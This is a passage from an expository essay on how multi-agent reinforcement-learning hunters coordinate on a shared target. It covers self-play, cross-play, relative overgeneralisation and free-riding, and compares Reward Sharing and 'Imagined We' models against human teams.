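Many learning methods improve a policy by following the *gradient*. They estimate how the expected reward would change if a probability went up slightly, then move it in the direction that increases the reward. Here the rate of change is 2q − 1 for the first hunter and 2p − 1 for the second, so a hunter gains by going left more often only if its partner goes left more than half the time. When p and q are both one half, both rates are zero. The hunters match half the time, and neither can do better by changing its own probability alone, although they would do better if both shifted in the same direction.

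This balance doesn't last, because training uses random samples, so the probabilities never stay at exactly one half. Suppose chance has moved p to 0.52 and q to 0.49. The gradients are then −0.02 for the first hunter and +0.04 for the second. With a step size of 0.1, p becomes 0.518 and q becomes 0.494. The gap between them shrinks by a fifth, and their average moves from 0.505 to 0.506, a fifth farther from one half. If the updates continue this way, both hunters go left every time after about 26 steps. If they had started at 0.51 and 0.48, they would both have ended up going right.

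So self-play solves the problem for hunters who train together, and they pass the test of convergence with each other. The prey they converge on depends on chance in the first few samples.

### Partners who trained apart

Researchers call it *cross-play* when agents from separate training runs are paired, such as one hunter from each of two runs. Each run was equally likely to end on the left or the right, so the two hunters match only half the time, no better than if they tossed coins, although each coordinated perfectly with its old partner. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that must avoid running into each other. Each training run teaches its robots to swerve either left or right, and robots from different runs crash half the time. The chimpanzees in Tomasello's account had a similar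 problem when they kept choosing the box they had settled on with an earlier partner.

Hunters are less likely to agree on a target when there are more hunters or more prey. Suppose three hunters choose independently and uniformly among k prey, and all three must choose the same one. The second and third each match the first with probability 1/k, so all three agree with probability 1/k², which is 1/4 for two prey and 1/16 for four.

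Players who haven't trained together can sometimes do better by choosing an option with a slightly lower reward. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) describes a game with ten levers. Two players get a reward of 1 if they both pull the same one of the first nine, or 0.9 if they both pull the tenth. Agents trained by self-play learn to pull one of the nine and never the tenth. Two such agents from different training runs match one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11. Only the tenth lever has a different reward, so two players who both look for the odd one out will get 0.9 every time, even if they haven't trained together.

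Hu and colleagues get agents to choose the 0.9 lever by changing the training. Their method, *other-play*, randomly relabels the nine equal levers for each player, so a habit like "pull the third lever" no longer helps the players match. The 0.9 lever keeps its label and becomes the best choice. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) builds the same restriction into the neural network. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends the idea to relabellings that leave the returns of good policies unchanged, even if they change the game in other ways, and reports better cross-play in every population of agents tested.

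The aim of this work is *zero-shot coordination*, which means working well with a new partner without practising together first. Other-play achieves it in the lever game because one lever stands out. Neither of two identical prey stands out, so agents trained with other-play would still choose the same one only half the time.

### When one prey is worth more

Learning together is easy if the left prey is worth 2 and the right one 1. The expected reward is then

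V = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The first hunter's gradient is 3q − 1, which is +0.5 when q is one half. The second hunter's is the same, so both immediately start going left more often and continue until they always go left. Chance has little effect on this outcome, so hunters from different runs will match too. But if both had started by going left less than a third of the time, both gradients would be negative and they would settle on the poorer prey.

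This game is harder than it looks for an agent that reasons about its partner. If the partner goes right, going right too earns a reward of 1 instead of 0. Both going right is therefore an equilibrium, as is both going left, because neither hunter can gain by switching alone. To choose between these equilibria, each hunter has to predict what the other will do, but the other's choice depends on the same kind of prediction. Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan (2022), in *The Paradox of Social Interaction*, argue that this circularity defeats most theories in which people coordinate by reading each other's minds. Stopping after a few levels of prediction doesn't help much, because working out what you think I will do is at least as hard as deciding what I will do.

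The gradient learner avoids the circle without having to model what its partner expects, because its partner starts out choosing at random. With such a partner, going left earns an average reward of 1 and going right earns 0.5.

People, however, usually find it obvious that both should go for the better prey, whatever they did before. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold explain this through *team reasoning*. Each person asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what you will do?", finds the best combination of actions, and does their part of it. The best combination is for both to go left, which rules out the poorer equilibrium. But each person needs some assurance that the other is reasoning in the same way, which raises the question of where that assurance comes from.

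Chater and colleagues accept that some form of reasoning as "we" is necessary, but ask how the "we" gets its preferences. Adding up what everyone wants can give the wrong answer. In one of their examples, when a gangster hands a stolen watch to his frightened sidekick, the sidekick looks at it and gives it back, but when the sidekick hands over a watch, the gangster keeps it. A team that maximised total benefit might let the poorer man have the watch, but neither the gangster nor the sidekick would expect that.

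Chater and colleagues propose *virtual bargaining* as an alternative. Each person works out what the two would agree on if they could talk, and then does it. They may use only what is common knowledge between them, which Chater and colleagues call *common ground*. Suppose two business rivals sit down at a small table where only one chair has a view of the sea. One rival lives far inland and the other sees the sea every day. If this is common ground, the inland visitor can take the good chair, but if each has only found it out by privately researching the other, rushing for that chair would be rude.

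Hunters with a shared reward have no conflict of interest to bargain over, so the part of this theory that helps them is common ground. If both can see that one stag is limping, or that both of them are already facing it, they can tell which one they would have agreed on. When the stags are alike, neither theory determines which one to hunt. Under team reasoning, both hunters should go after the same stag, but either stag would do. Chater and colleagues point out that a hint works only if both people interpret it in the same way, which is another coordination problem.

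### When a mismatch is costly

Risk can also keep a team away from its best option. The usual example is the stag hunt, in which each hunter can go for a stag, which takes two, or a hare, which takes one. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give these payoffs:

- If both hunt the stag, each gets 4.
- If one hunts the stag and the other a hare, the stag hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3.
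- If both hunt hares, each gets 1.

Suppose the partner hunts the stag with probability q. Hunting the stag is then worth 4q on average, and hunting a hare is worth 1 + 2q. Both are worth 2 when q is one half, so a hunter who thinks q is even slightly lower should take the hare. Leibo and colleagues describe the motive as fear, since nobody can get more than 4 by abandoning a partner. Zhao (2023), in *Imagined We*, warns that agents trained directly on such rewards can easily end up hunting hares.

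Sharing the reward removes this particular problem. If both hunters receive the total, two stag hunters get 8 each, a stag hunter and a hare hunter get 3 each, and two hare hunters get 2 each. Hunting the stag is now better whether the partner hunts the stag (8 against 3) or a hare (3 against 2). Partial sharing can help too. Leibo and colleagues trained two wolves in a simulated hunt where both received a reward for a capture if both were near the prey. The wolves hunted together more often when the reward for joint captures was larger, or when a wolf could be farther away and still receive it.

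Sharing a reward doesn't help when mismatched actions penalize the whole team. Suppose two hunters can charge a boar (A), stay put (B) or chase a deer (C). Charging together earns the team 8, but a lone charge gets somebody hurt and loses the team 12. The rewards below, which both hunters receive, are from a test game in Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), *Potentially Optimal Joint Actions Recognition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The boar and deer are added to make the game easier to picture.

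| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hunter chooses A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Hunter chooses B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Hunter chooses C** | −12 | 0 | 7.9 |

Early in training, the partner is exploring and picks each action a third of the time. The hunter's average rewards are then

A: (8 − 12 − 12) / 3 ≈ −5.3

B: (−12 + 0 + 0) / 3 = −4

C: (−12 + 0 + 7.9) / 3 ≈ −1.4

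The action that belongs to the best combination looks like the worst choice because the learner judges it by its average result over everything the partner happened to do, although it would work very well with the right partner. Researchers call this *relative overgeneralisation*. As both hunters learn to avoid A, each has even less reason to try it. If they were already charging together, they would have no reason to stop. Against a partner who chooses either A or C, A is the better choice if the partner picks it at least about half the time.

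Some popular algorithms have an extra difficulty with such games. QMIX gives each agent its own estimate for each action and combines these into a team estimate, which can never fall when an agent's estimate rises. This lets each agent act alone after training, but it makes it hard to represent an action that is excellent or terrible depending on what the partner does. In the game above, QMIX valued a joint charge at −8.1 instead of 8 and settled on the deer, a loss of only 0.1. In *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a version in which chasing the deer together earns 0. QMIX made a similar mistake there, and the team lost the full 8. In both tests, the agents explored at random throughout training, which is about as hard as conditions get.

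Newer algorithms can overcome the problem. Huang and colleagues' method, POW, trains an additional network that looks at whole combinations of actions and picks out those that might be optimal. The main network then learns only from these combinations, so the results of lone charges no longer drag down the estimate for charging together. Huang and colleagues also tested it in a simulated hunt where every attempt at capture without a partner's help costs the whole team a penalty:

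| Algorithm | Return with a penalty of 4 | Return with a penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX, VDN and QPLEX | 0 | 0 |
| OW-QMIX | 8 | 0 |
| CW-QMIX | 16 | 8 |
| ResQ | 40 | 0 |
| QMIX, VDN or QPLEX with POW | 40 | 40 |

These scores are averages over five runs. One successful run out of five would give a score of 8, and two would give 16, so the algorithms with those scores may have found the solution occasionally, by luck. The advantage is smaller in StarCraft battles, a standard benchmark where such traps are less common. QMIX won at least 98 per cent of games on two of the three maps with or without POW, but on the third, POW raised its win rate from 69 to 95 per cent.

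Zhang and colleagues change how the agents explore instead. A second network estimates the best return each action can achieve, giving little weight to results below its estimate. Agents favour actions with high estimates when they explore, so two agents are more likely to try the risky action at the same moment. In their hunt, a joint capture earned a reward of 10 and a lone attempt brought a penalty of up to 4. When the penalty was 4, QMIX learned to do nothing, for a return of zero, whether it used ordinary random exploration, added noise or a curiosity bonus. With optimistic exploration, it learned to hunt.

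Neither method gives the agents a representation of a joint goal, so they are still standard reinforcement-learning agents. The methods also don't help agents that haven't trained together choose between equally good options. If the agents also received a reward of 8 for both staying put, each agent's record of the best achievable result would rank A and B equally, and chance during training would again have to break the tie.

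### Letting others do the chasing

A team can also fail because some of its members leave the work to others. Suppose six hunters split a reward of 10 equally, and running takes 0.3 from the runner's own reward. If one hunter runs, the chance of a catch goes up by 10 percentage points. That adds 1 to the team's expected reward from the catch but only about 0.17 to the runner's share, which is less than the 0.3 it loses. Each hunter therefore does better by standing still.

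Zhao tested this in a simulated hunt, using MADDPG to train groups of two to six predators. Two features of the hunt matter most here. One is how the predators divided the reward for a kill:

share of predator i ∝ (dᵢ + 1 − k)^(−s)

Here dᵢ is the predator's distance from the kill, k is the smallest possible distance between two agents, and s is a "selfishness" index. When s is 0, every predator gets the same share. When s is 2, a predator one unit farther away than the killer gets a quarter of the killer's share, and higher values concentrate the reward further. Zhao also varied the penalty for movement, which was proportional to the force each predator used, as well as group size and prey speed.

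Equal sharing did badly once movement had a cost. Predators that shared equally gained no reward when the cost ratio reached 0.01, while the most selfish ones still performed well at 0.03, the highest ratio in the study. Larger groups of selfish predators made more kills, but larger groups of equal sharers made the same number or fewer. In groups of six, the most selfish predators did best. Zhao concludes that sharing created a free-rider problem.

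This problem arises when hunters share the catch but each bears its own penalty for running. If every hunter in the first example received the team's whole reward minus everybody's running penalties, a run with a penalty of 0.3 would add 0.7 to the runner's own reward, so the hunter would run. Sharing the penalties as well as the catch therefore removes the incentive to free-ride. In Zhao's study, the selfish division may also have had a second advantage, because each predator's reward better reflected whether its own movements had helped. With equal shares, a predator that stood still while the others made a kill received the same reward as they did. The experiment doesn't fully separate this difficulty in learning from the incentive to save effort.

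Learning can fail even when the incentives are right. An agent whose teammates already do well may learn to do very little, because its own exploration mostly gets in their way. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, calls these *lazy agents* and develops a way to detect them. He trains each agent to base its decisions on concepts that people can understand, such as its own position or a teammate's orientation, then interferes with those concepts one at a time and measures how much performance drops. The drop caused by interfering with an agent's concepts about itself shows how lazy it is.

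Grupen's results on sharing seem to conflict with Zhao's. He finds that a mutual reward is necessary for sophisticated coordination in a pursuit game, where slower pursuers have to coordinate more closely to catch the evader. The two results may both be right, since selfish rewards keep predators moving when movement is penalized, while a mutual reward makes it worthwhile for one pursuer to block an escape route so that another can make the catch. But under a mutual reward, Grupen's pursuers learned strategies that steered captures towards one of them, and they spread captures evenly only when he built a symmetry between teammates into their policies. The mutual reward favors neither arrangement because the team receives the same amount whoever makes the catch.

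### What memory and movement change

The hunters in the matching game choose once, without seeing each other. If they can play repeatedly and remember what happened, they need only keep their choices after a match and choose again at random after a mismatch to settle on the same prey. With two hunters and two prey, they have an even chance of matching in each round until they match, so they will have settled on one prey by the fifth round about 97 per cent of the time. Treutlein and colleagues cite an algorithm of this kind that Craig Boutilier published in 1999.

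A standard agent with recurrent memory can learn this rule, because it is an ordinary policy whose input includes the previous round. The rule is slow for three hunters. With k prey, all three choose the same one with probability 1/k² in each round, so agreement takes an average of four rounds with two prey and 16 with four. The hunters can agree sooner if any two who match keep their choice while the third joins them. With two prey, at least two of the three always match, so they all agree by the second round. With four prey, agreement takes 2.5 rounds on average.

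Agents that share a reward can still fail to coordinate if they follow different rules. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a two-round game in which two players each choose one of two levers, and see each other's first choice before making the second. In each round they get +1 if their choices match and −1 if they don't. If they can't rely on the levers' labels, the best they can do in the first round is pick at random, for an average of 0. If they match, they can both repeat their choices or both switch, and either plan gets them +1 in the second round. If they don't match, they pick at random again. Both plans have an expected total of 0.5, but if one player repeats after a match while the other switches, they get −1 in the second round.

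But if one player repeats and the other switches, a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second, and the expected total is −0.5. When Treutlein and colleagues trained recurrent networks on this game with other-play, some runs produced repeaters and others produced switchers. Memory could help the players coordinate on a lever only if they also coordinated on how to use it.

Treutlein and colleagues found a formal solution: score the competing policies with a function everyone has agreed on in advance. They don't think it is satisfactory, since people who can agree on an arbitrary scoring function could have agreed on a lever. They suggest that a preference for simplicity could justify repeating, which is probably what most people would do. That preference has to come from something other than the reward, because the reward is the same for repeating and switching.

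Ordinary self-play also gives agents little reason to learn "stay if we matched". Two hunters who train together can learn to go left from the first round, which earns more reward than spending a few rounds finding out where to go. The rule is useful only if training includes unfamiliar partners or scrambled labels.

In a real hunt, the hunters move through space and can usually see each other, so they may not need any memory. Suppose two hunters stand at the midpoint of a line, five steps from a prey at each end. Both must reach the same prey, which stays where it is. If each takes a random first step and both happen to go left, the left prey is four steps away and the right one six. With a catch worth 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, going left together is now worth about 7.3 and going right together about 5.9. The first step has turned a choice between equally good prey into a game with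 one better option, which gradient learners can solve.

If the first steps go in opposite directions, the two prey are still equally good for the team and the hunters can try again. If they then both step left, the hunter farther from the left prey can reach it in five more steps, while the one farther from the right prey would need seven. Each pair of steps has an even chance of breaking the tie, as each round did under "stay if we matched". The hunters' positions record the team's earlier choice, so a policy that looks only at the current state can read that choice from the map, and a newly arrived partner may be able to do so too.

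The 1/16 chance that three hunters pick the same one of four prey applies to a single blind choice, and is a poor guide to how often a trained team will agree in a hunt that lasts many steps. The hunters' positions can indicate which prey the team is chasing, but they are an unreliable record because prey run away and a new one may turn up closer to one of the hunters. Zhao reports that MADDPG teams caught less as the number of prey rose from one to four, apparently because each predator went after the prey nearest to it.

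### What the reward leaves open

In the first game, exchanging the names of the two prey turns p into 1 − p and q into 1 − q but leaves the expected reward V the same. Any calculation that uses only the reward therefore can't single out one of the prey. For the same reason, it can't choose between repeating and switching in the two-lever game. Luck in training, where the hunters happen to be standing, a convention, or a conversation may break the tie.

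People's joint intentions often begin just as arbitrarily. The hunters who agreed on the ridge stag could just as well have tossed a coin. So an arbitrary choice of target isn't evidence that a trained team lacks a joint intention. A network can still learn to represent the team's target when the reward is shared. But as with an agent acting alone, training favours keeping that target only when doing so increases the reward.

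The shared reward also can't represent one hunter's complaint against another. If one hunter leaves halfway up the ridge and the stag escapes, all three receive the same 0, including the one who left. They may learn from that reward to hunt better next time, but it doesn't show that anyone let the others down.

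## What happens when a team must choose among several equally good goals?

Researchers at Zhejiang University and the University of California, Los Angeles, have turned the hunters' problem into a computer game. Three players who can't communicate chase stags that run faster than they do, with one, two or four stags on the screen. The researchers compared teams of people with artificial teams that learn from a shared reward and with artificial teams in which each hunter works out what the team as a whole is trying to do.

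The group had tested the second kind in 2020, with only two hunters and no people for comparison. *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2022) reported the first full comparison, with 33 students in 11 teams of three. Each student had a separate monitor and used an Xbox controller to move a coloured circle, the hunter, around an open field. The stags were smaller circles that a program steered away from the hunters. Each team played 20 rounds with each number of stags, and the students' pay depended on how well they did.

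The whole team scored a point whenever a hunter touched a stag. *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Collective Hunting*, a workshop paper by Gong, Tang and colleagues on the same experiment, defines a touch as any frame in which a hunter was within 2.5 degrees of visual angle of a stag. (The hunters' circles were 1.9 degrees across.) A hunter that stayed within that distance for three frames therefore earned three points, so cornering a stag scored more than brushing past it.

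A lone hunter was unlikely to corner a faster stag, so a team did best by chasing one stag at a time, and it didn't matter which. Moving carried no penalty, so nobody had a reason to free-ride. Extra stags didn't make the task harder in principle, because a team facing four could ignore three and do about as well as with one. If a team's score fell as stags were added, it was probably because its members had trouble choosing one or staying with it.

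### The Reward Sharing model

The first artificial team is standard in the sense used here. Tang and colleagues trained it with MADDPG and called it the Reward Sharing model because all three hunters receive the same reward.

At each time step, a hunter's policy turns its current observations into a push in some direction. During training, as Zhao explains, the algorithm adds random noise to the push so that the hunter tries new movements. It stores the hunters' observations, actions and rewards, along with what they observed next. It then draws random batches from this store to correct each critic's estimate of how good a combination of pushes was, and to shift each policy towards pushes that the critic scores more highly.

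Tang and colleagues trained a separate Reward Sharing team for each number of stags, so the team that faced four stags had practised with four. They also credit the model with a forerunner of mind-reading, because it evaluates each hunter's push given what the others are likely to do. But the model has no variable for which stag the team is pursuing. The hunters can agree on a stag only if their policies produce that agreement from what each hunter currently observes.

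### The Imagined We model

The second model draws on Gilbert's idea that people who are jointly committed act "as a body". Each hunter imagines a single agent, called "We", that controls all three hunters as if they were its limbs, and then tries to work out which stag this agent is trying to catch. No central program gives orders. Each hunter has its own version of "We", and in that respect the model resembles Searle's account, where a we-intention is in one person's head, as much as Gilbert's.

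A hunter goes through the same cycle at every time step:

1. It has a probability for each stag being the team's target, and it draws one stag at random according to those probabilities.
2. It plans how all three hunters should move to catch that stag.
3. It carries out its own part of the plan and expects the others to carry out theirs.
4. It observes what all three hunters actually did, itself included.
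5. It updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and starts again.

The rule in the last step is

P(target | movements) ∝ P(movements | target) × P(target)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A stag becomes a more probable target if the hunters moved as a team chasing it would.

Planning in the second step requires knowing how three hunters catch a stag. Tang and colleagues took this knowledge from the Reward Sharing team that had trained with a single stag, rather than writing it in by hand. The two models are identical when there is only one stag, because there is nothing to infer. With two or four stags, the Imagined We hunters apply the same one-stag policy to whichever stag they have drawn, without further training.

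Because a hunter draws one stag, it never moves towards a point between two of them to keep both within reach. Gong and colleagues connect this with the exclusivity of intention, where settling on one option removes the freedom to choose and the future is no longer open-ended.

### One update with numbers

Suppose there are four stags, by the ridge, the river, the wood and the marsh, each in a different direction from the hunters. The hunters, Red, Green and Blue, start with a probability of 0.25 for each. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that when the team is after a particular stag, each hunter steps towards it with probability 0.7 and towards each of the other three with probability 0.1. (The real model gets these probabilities from its trained policy.)

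Red and Green happen to draw the ridge stag and step towards it. Blue draws the river stag and steps the other way. All three then see two steps towards the ridge and one towards the river.

| Stag | Probability before | Chance of these steps if it were the target | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.25 | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.049 | 0.845 |
| River | 0.25 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.007 | 0.121 |
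| Wood | 0.25 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.017 |
| Marsh | 0.25 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.017 |

The last column comes from dividing each number in the third column by their sum, 0.058. The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel out. Blue now assigns most of the probability to the team being after the ridge stag, although Blue has just been heading for the river.

Before this step, the chance that all three would draw the same stag was 1/16, or about 6 per cent. Now it is about 60 per cent, nearly all of it from the chance that all three draw the ridge stag (0.845³). If all three step towards the ridge next, the ridge stag's probability rises above 0.999, and they will almost always draw the same stag from then on.

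If the hunters had set off towards three different stags, each of those stags would have ended up with a probability of about 0.32, and the fourth with about 0.05. The hunters would have had only about a 10 per cent chance of agreeing on the next draw. But they draw again at every time step, so eventually two of them will move the same way and the third will probably follow.

The model also makes the hunters persist. In this example, each step in which all three head for the ridge multiplies the odds of the ridge stag over any other by 343. If Blue later wanders off towards the river while Red and Green carry on, each step still multiplies the odds of the ridge stag over the river stag by seven. The update does not include how easy each stag would be to catch, so a stag that strays close to the hunters does not tempt them directly. The hunters also cannot object when one of them leaves, and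 the two who remain go on planning as if the third were still doing its part.

### What the teams did

The Reward Sharing teams scored less with two stags on the screen than with one, and less again with four. The Imagined We teams' scores didn't change significantly, while people scored more with four stags than with one or two. The number of stags accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in the Reward Sharing teams' scores, 31 per cent in people's, and a statistically insignificant 7 per cent in the Imagined We teams'.

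Tang and colleagues also looked at how long the hunters stayed in contact with a stag. Contact for one time step might be a glancing hit, while contact for three or more suggests that the hunters had cornered the stag. With both two and four stags, people got the largest share of their points from long contacts, followed by the Imagined We hunters and then the Reward Sharing hunters.

Since nobody had told the students to aim for long contacts, Tang and colleagues suggest that people care about the quality of a hunt for its own sake, or at least agree about it without instruction. But they chose this analysis after seeing the other results, and long contacts also earned more points, so a team that only wanted a high score would have tried to corner stags too. The result is better evidence that people were good at surrounding a stag than that they valued doing so.

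### An awkward finding about agreement

If joint commitment explains the scores, the hunters in successful teams should have been going after the same stag. Tang and colleagues tested this by measuring how widely each team's touches were spread over the stags. Their measure was entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of touches that went to stag i. If all the touches went to one stag, H is 0. If they were spread evenly, H is 1 with two stags and 2 with four. A low value was supposed to show that the hunters had the same target.

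| | People | Imagined We | Reward Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as stags increase | Highest with four | No significant change | Falls each time |
| Share of points from long contacts | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
| Spread of touches, two stags | Middle | Lowest | Highest |
| Spread of touches, four stags | About the same as Imagined We | About the same as people | Lowest |

With two stags, the measure came out as expected. With four, the Reward Sharing team's touches were the most concentrated, even though its scores had dropped the most. Yet Tang and colleagues write in their discussion that this team showed much lower goal consistency than the Imagined We team, which is true only with two stags. Describing the same results in a later thesis, co-author Zhao reported that the Reward Sharing model had the lowest entropy with both two and four stags, which contradicts the 2022 figures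 for two.

Zhao and the 2022 paper both conclude that the Imagined We model resembles people more closely. With four stags, the entropies reasonably support this conclusion. But resembling people is different from agreeing on a target, and measured by entropy, the Reward Sharing team agreed more than people did.

The problem may be that entropy is a poor measure of whether a team agrees on a target. Suppose three hunters always stay together and corner each of the four stags in turn, touching each one 25 times. They agree on a target throughout, but their entropy is 2, the highest possible, because their touches are spread evenly. If each hunter instead chases a different stag and only one ever manages a touch, the team's entropy is 0 without any agreement. A team that rarely touches stags can also have low entropy because it has so few touches to spread. The same could be true of a Reward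 Sharing team that learned during training to favour one stag but not to surround it.

Any of these could account for the finding with four stags, and the published figures don't show which does. A better measure would estimate at every moment which stag each hunter was heading for and count how often all three were heading for the same one. The 2022 experiment shows that the Reward Sharing team did worse with more stags, but without such a measure it gives only mixed evidence that the team did worse because its members disagreed about the target.

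### Replacing one person with a model

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the artificial hunters could follow people's choice of stag. They replayed the recorded hunts of the human teams, replacing one of the three people with a hunter from one of the models, and compared the spread of touches in the new team with that in the original. The match was much closer when the replacement was an Imagined We hunter, by about 8 standard deviations with two stags and 17 with four.

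This suggests that an Imagined We hunter can infer which stag two people are chasing just by watching them move, although Tang and colleagues never trained it on human movements. The model is well suited to this because, in the worked example, two hunters who agree easily outweigh a third.

But the other two hunters were recordings, so they couldn't wait for the new hunter, adapt to its mistakes or give up on it. The stags were also recordings and didn't run from the new hunter. The simulation therefore tested how well a model follows people, but not how well people and the model adjust to each other.

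### Live teams and outside observers

The scores, entropies and simulated replacements above all come from the 2022 study. The group's next study, *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an “Imagined We”* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* and included three experiments.

The first experiment varied both the number and speed of the prey. People and Imagined We teams performed well regardless of number or speed, but Reward Sharing teams did not. This makes the earlier result more convincing, because the Imagined We model's advantage did not depend on the prey moving at one particular speed.

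The newer study also recorded *catches* separately from touches. In one example from its published data, the hunters touched the four prey 118, 3, 5 and 2 times, and all 15 catches were of the first prey. The entropy of those touches is about 0.5, far below the maximum of 2, as expected if the team had settled on one prey. However, a single example can't show how typical this was.

The example lists all four prey as the same orange. In 2022 the stags were slightly different shades, so over 20 rounds a team of people could have fallen into the habit of starting with, say, the palest. That habit would have let them coordinate without inferring each other's intentions, and identical colours prevent it.

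In the second experiment, people watched hunts and rated how much each hunter had contributed to the catch. They gave high ratings to every member of the human and Imagined We teams, including hunters that were far from the prey. A distant hunter may contribute a great deal by blocking the prey's escape. Tang and colleagues (2025) take the ratings as a sign of sophisticated cooperation, and they do count against the explanation that a single skilled hunter made the catch without help from the others.

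The ratings are weaker evidence of how the hunters chose their movements. Two groups can make the same movements for different reasons, as Searle's dancers and the people running from the rain do. In the 2022 version of the Imagined We model, three hunters surround a stag by following a policy learned through shared reward. If the newer version works the same way, reinforcement learning produced part of what the observers rated highly.

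In the third experiment, people and artificial hunters played live games together, so each could respond to the other. Teams of people and Imagined We hunters performed about as well as all-human teams, and people had a similar experience playing in both. Performance and experience both got worse as the experimenters replaced more of a team's members with Reward Sharing hunters.

Two of the study's demonstration videos show how this can happen. In one, an Imagined We hunter first follows one person's prey, then switches to another just as the second person joins in. It eventually switches back, and all three end up chasing the same prey. In the other, two people start chasing the same prey while a Reward Sharing hunter keeps chasing a different one. One person then abandons the shared target, and each of the three finishes the round chasing a different prey.

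The second video suggests that an unresponsive partner can break up an agreement between the other two, perhaps because two hunters can't easily catch the prey without the third. The first video shows a weakness of the Imagined We model. The hunter draws its target at random at every step, so until the evidence is strong, it may leave a partner for no reason the partner can see. The researchers presumably picked clips that illustrate their argument, so neither clip shows how often these behaviors occur.

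The live games with people are stronger evidence for the Imagined We model than its success with copies of itself. It is not surprising that copies come to agree, since they share an inference method and a trained policy that people don't have. If the Imagined We hunters used the one-stag policy from 2022, they had never practised with people, and neither had the Reward Sharing hunters, so lack of practice alone would not explain why only one of the two models worked well with people.

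### Was joint commitment what made the difference?

Tang and colleagues (2025) conclude that people cooperate through a joint commitment that keeps the team on one goal, and that sharing a reward is not enough. The experiments partly support this. A team whose members infer a common target clearly did better than a team trained with MADDPG alone, but the two models differ in many ways, and it is harder to tell which difference was responsible.

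The Imagined We model builds on reinforcement learning, which supplies its planner, and adds a way of deciding which stag to hunt. Once its three hunters have drawn the same stag, they are in effect a Reward Sharing team hunting one stag. So the experiments provide no evidence that training on a shared reward fails to produce skilled teamwork, and they even depend on such training having produced it. *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* also reports that reward-trained predators can learn to divide roles when chasing a single prey.

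Its designers also give it knowledge that the Reward Sharing model lacks: what the possible targets are, that the team is pursuing exactly one of them, and that everyone is cooperating. The Reward Sharing hunters would have to learn by trial and error that staying together earns more reward. The assumption of a single target is more or less right in this game, since the stags are too fast for one hunter. If the prey were slow enough for one hunter to catch, a team that always sent all three hunters after one animal would waste most of its effort.

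A simple rule could show how much of the benefit comes from the assumption and how much from inferring an intention. Hunters with the same one-stag policy would always chase the stag closest to the midpoint between the three of them, and stay with it for the rest of the round. They could all identify that stag from the screen, so they would agree at once without thinking about what "We" intend. If this team scored as well as the Imagined We team, having any common target would be enough to explain the scores. The rule would probably fail with human partners, who might pick a different stag. Watching what partners do matters more in mixed teams, so the live games are again the more informative part of the research.

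The two kinds of team also differ in memory. In the version of MADDPG that Zhao describes, a Reward Sharing hunter's push depends only on its current observations. An Imagined We hunter carries its probabilities from one step to the next, which gives it a record of what the team has been doing. A Reward Sharing team with recurrent memory would still be a standard team and would make the comparison fairer.

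The Reward Sharing model's scores fell because its training did not find the best policy, not because its agents cared only about reward. Agents that truly maximised the shared reward would do at least as well with four stags as with one, because they could ignore three of them. The Imagined We hunters also earned more of the same reward, so a better policy existed. The Reward Sharing hunters may have got stuck going after whichever prey was nearest to each of them.

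That is an important weakness for anyone who wants to train agents this way, but it leaves open whether a better algorithm could learn to hold a common target from reward alone. The researchers chose MADDPG because it does well with one prey, which makes it a sensible baseline, but it dates from 2017. Newer methods such as POW have overcome other coordination failures found in older algorithms. The hunting experiments don't test any of these methods, so the results apply to MADDPG as trained here, and only more tentatively to reinforcement learning in general.

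People don't fit the conclusion perfectly either. With four stags, people in the 2022 study outscored both models and did better than they had with one. If they had picked one stag and ignored the rest, the extra stags should not have helped. With two stags, they also spread their touches more widely than the Imagined We hunters did.

Tang and colleagues suggest that people were splitting up. When two hunters already had a stag under control, the third may have gone after another. The Imagined We model can't do this because it treats the three hunters as a single group with a single target. The researchers consider this limitation the next problem to solve. Alternatively, people might have stayed together and moved to another stag when it came within easy reach. The total scores would be much the same in both cases.

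Neither would mean that people lacked a joint intention. Bratman's account allows partners to have different sub-plans as long as these mesh, and the students may have shared the goal of scoring as many points as possible, with each stag only a means to that goal. If so, a hunter who left to start on a second stag would still be contributing to what the team intended. But joint commitment would then be harder to detect, because a committed hunter might either stay with a stag or leave it. To distinguish a hunter who is helping the team elsewhere from one who has abandoned it, researchers would need to know whether the first stag was already under control and whether the other two hunters adjusted when the third left.

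The game also gives people little chance to show that they would persist for a partner's sake. All players receive every point, and chasing one stag is usually the best way to score, so a selfish player would have acted much like a committed one. Hamann and colleagues separated the two motives in children by giving one child its reward early. The hunting game could do the same by giving one player all their points halfway through a round, while the other two still needed that player's help to earn any. A player who kept hunting after that could not be doing it to raise their own score.

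## Does successful coordination by trained agents count as joint intention?

The Reward Sharing hunters did badly when they had to settle on one stag among several. Agents trained only on reward can hunt together very well when there is a single prey, because they don't have to settle on a target. The best evidence comes from *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, which Kazushi Tsutsui and colleagues published in *eLife* in 2024.

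### Predators that divide the work

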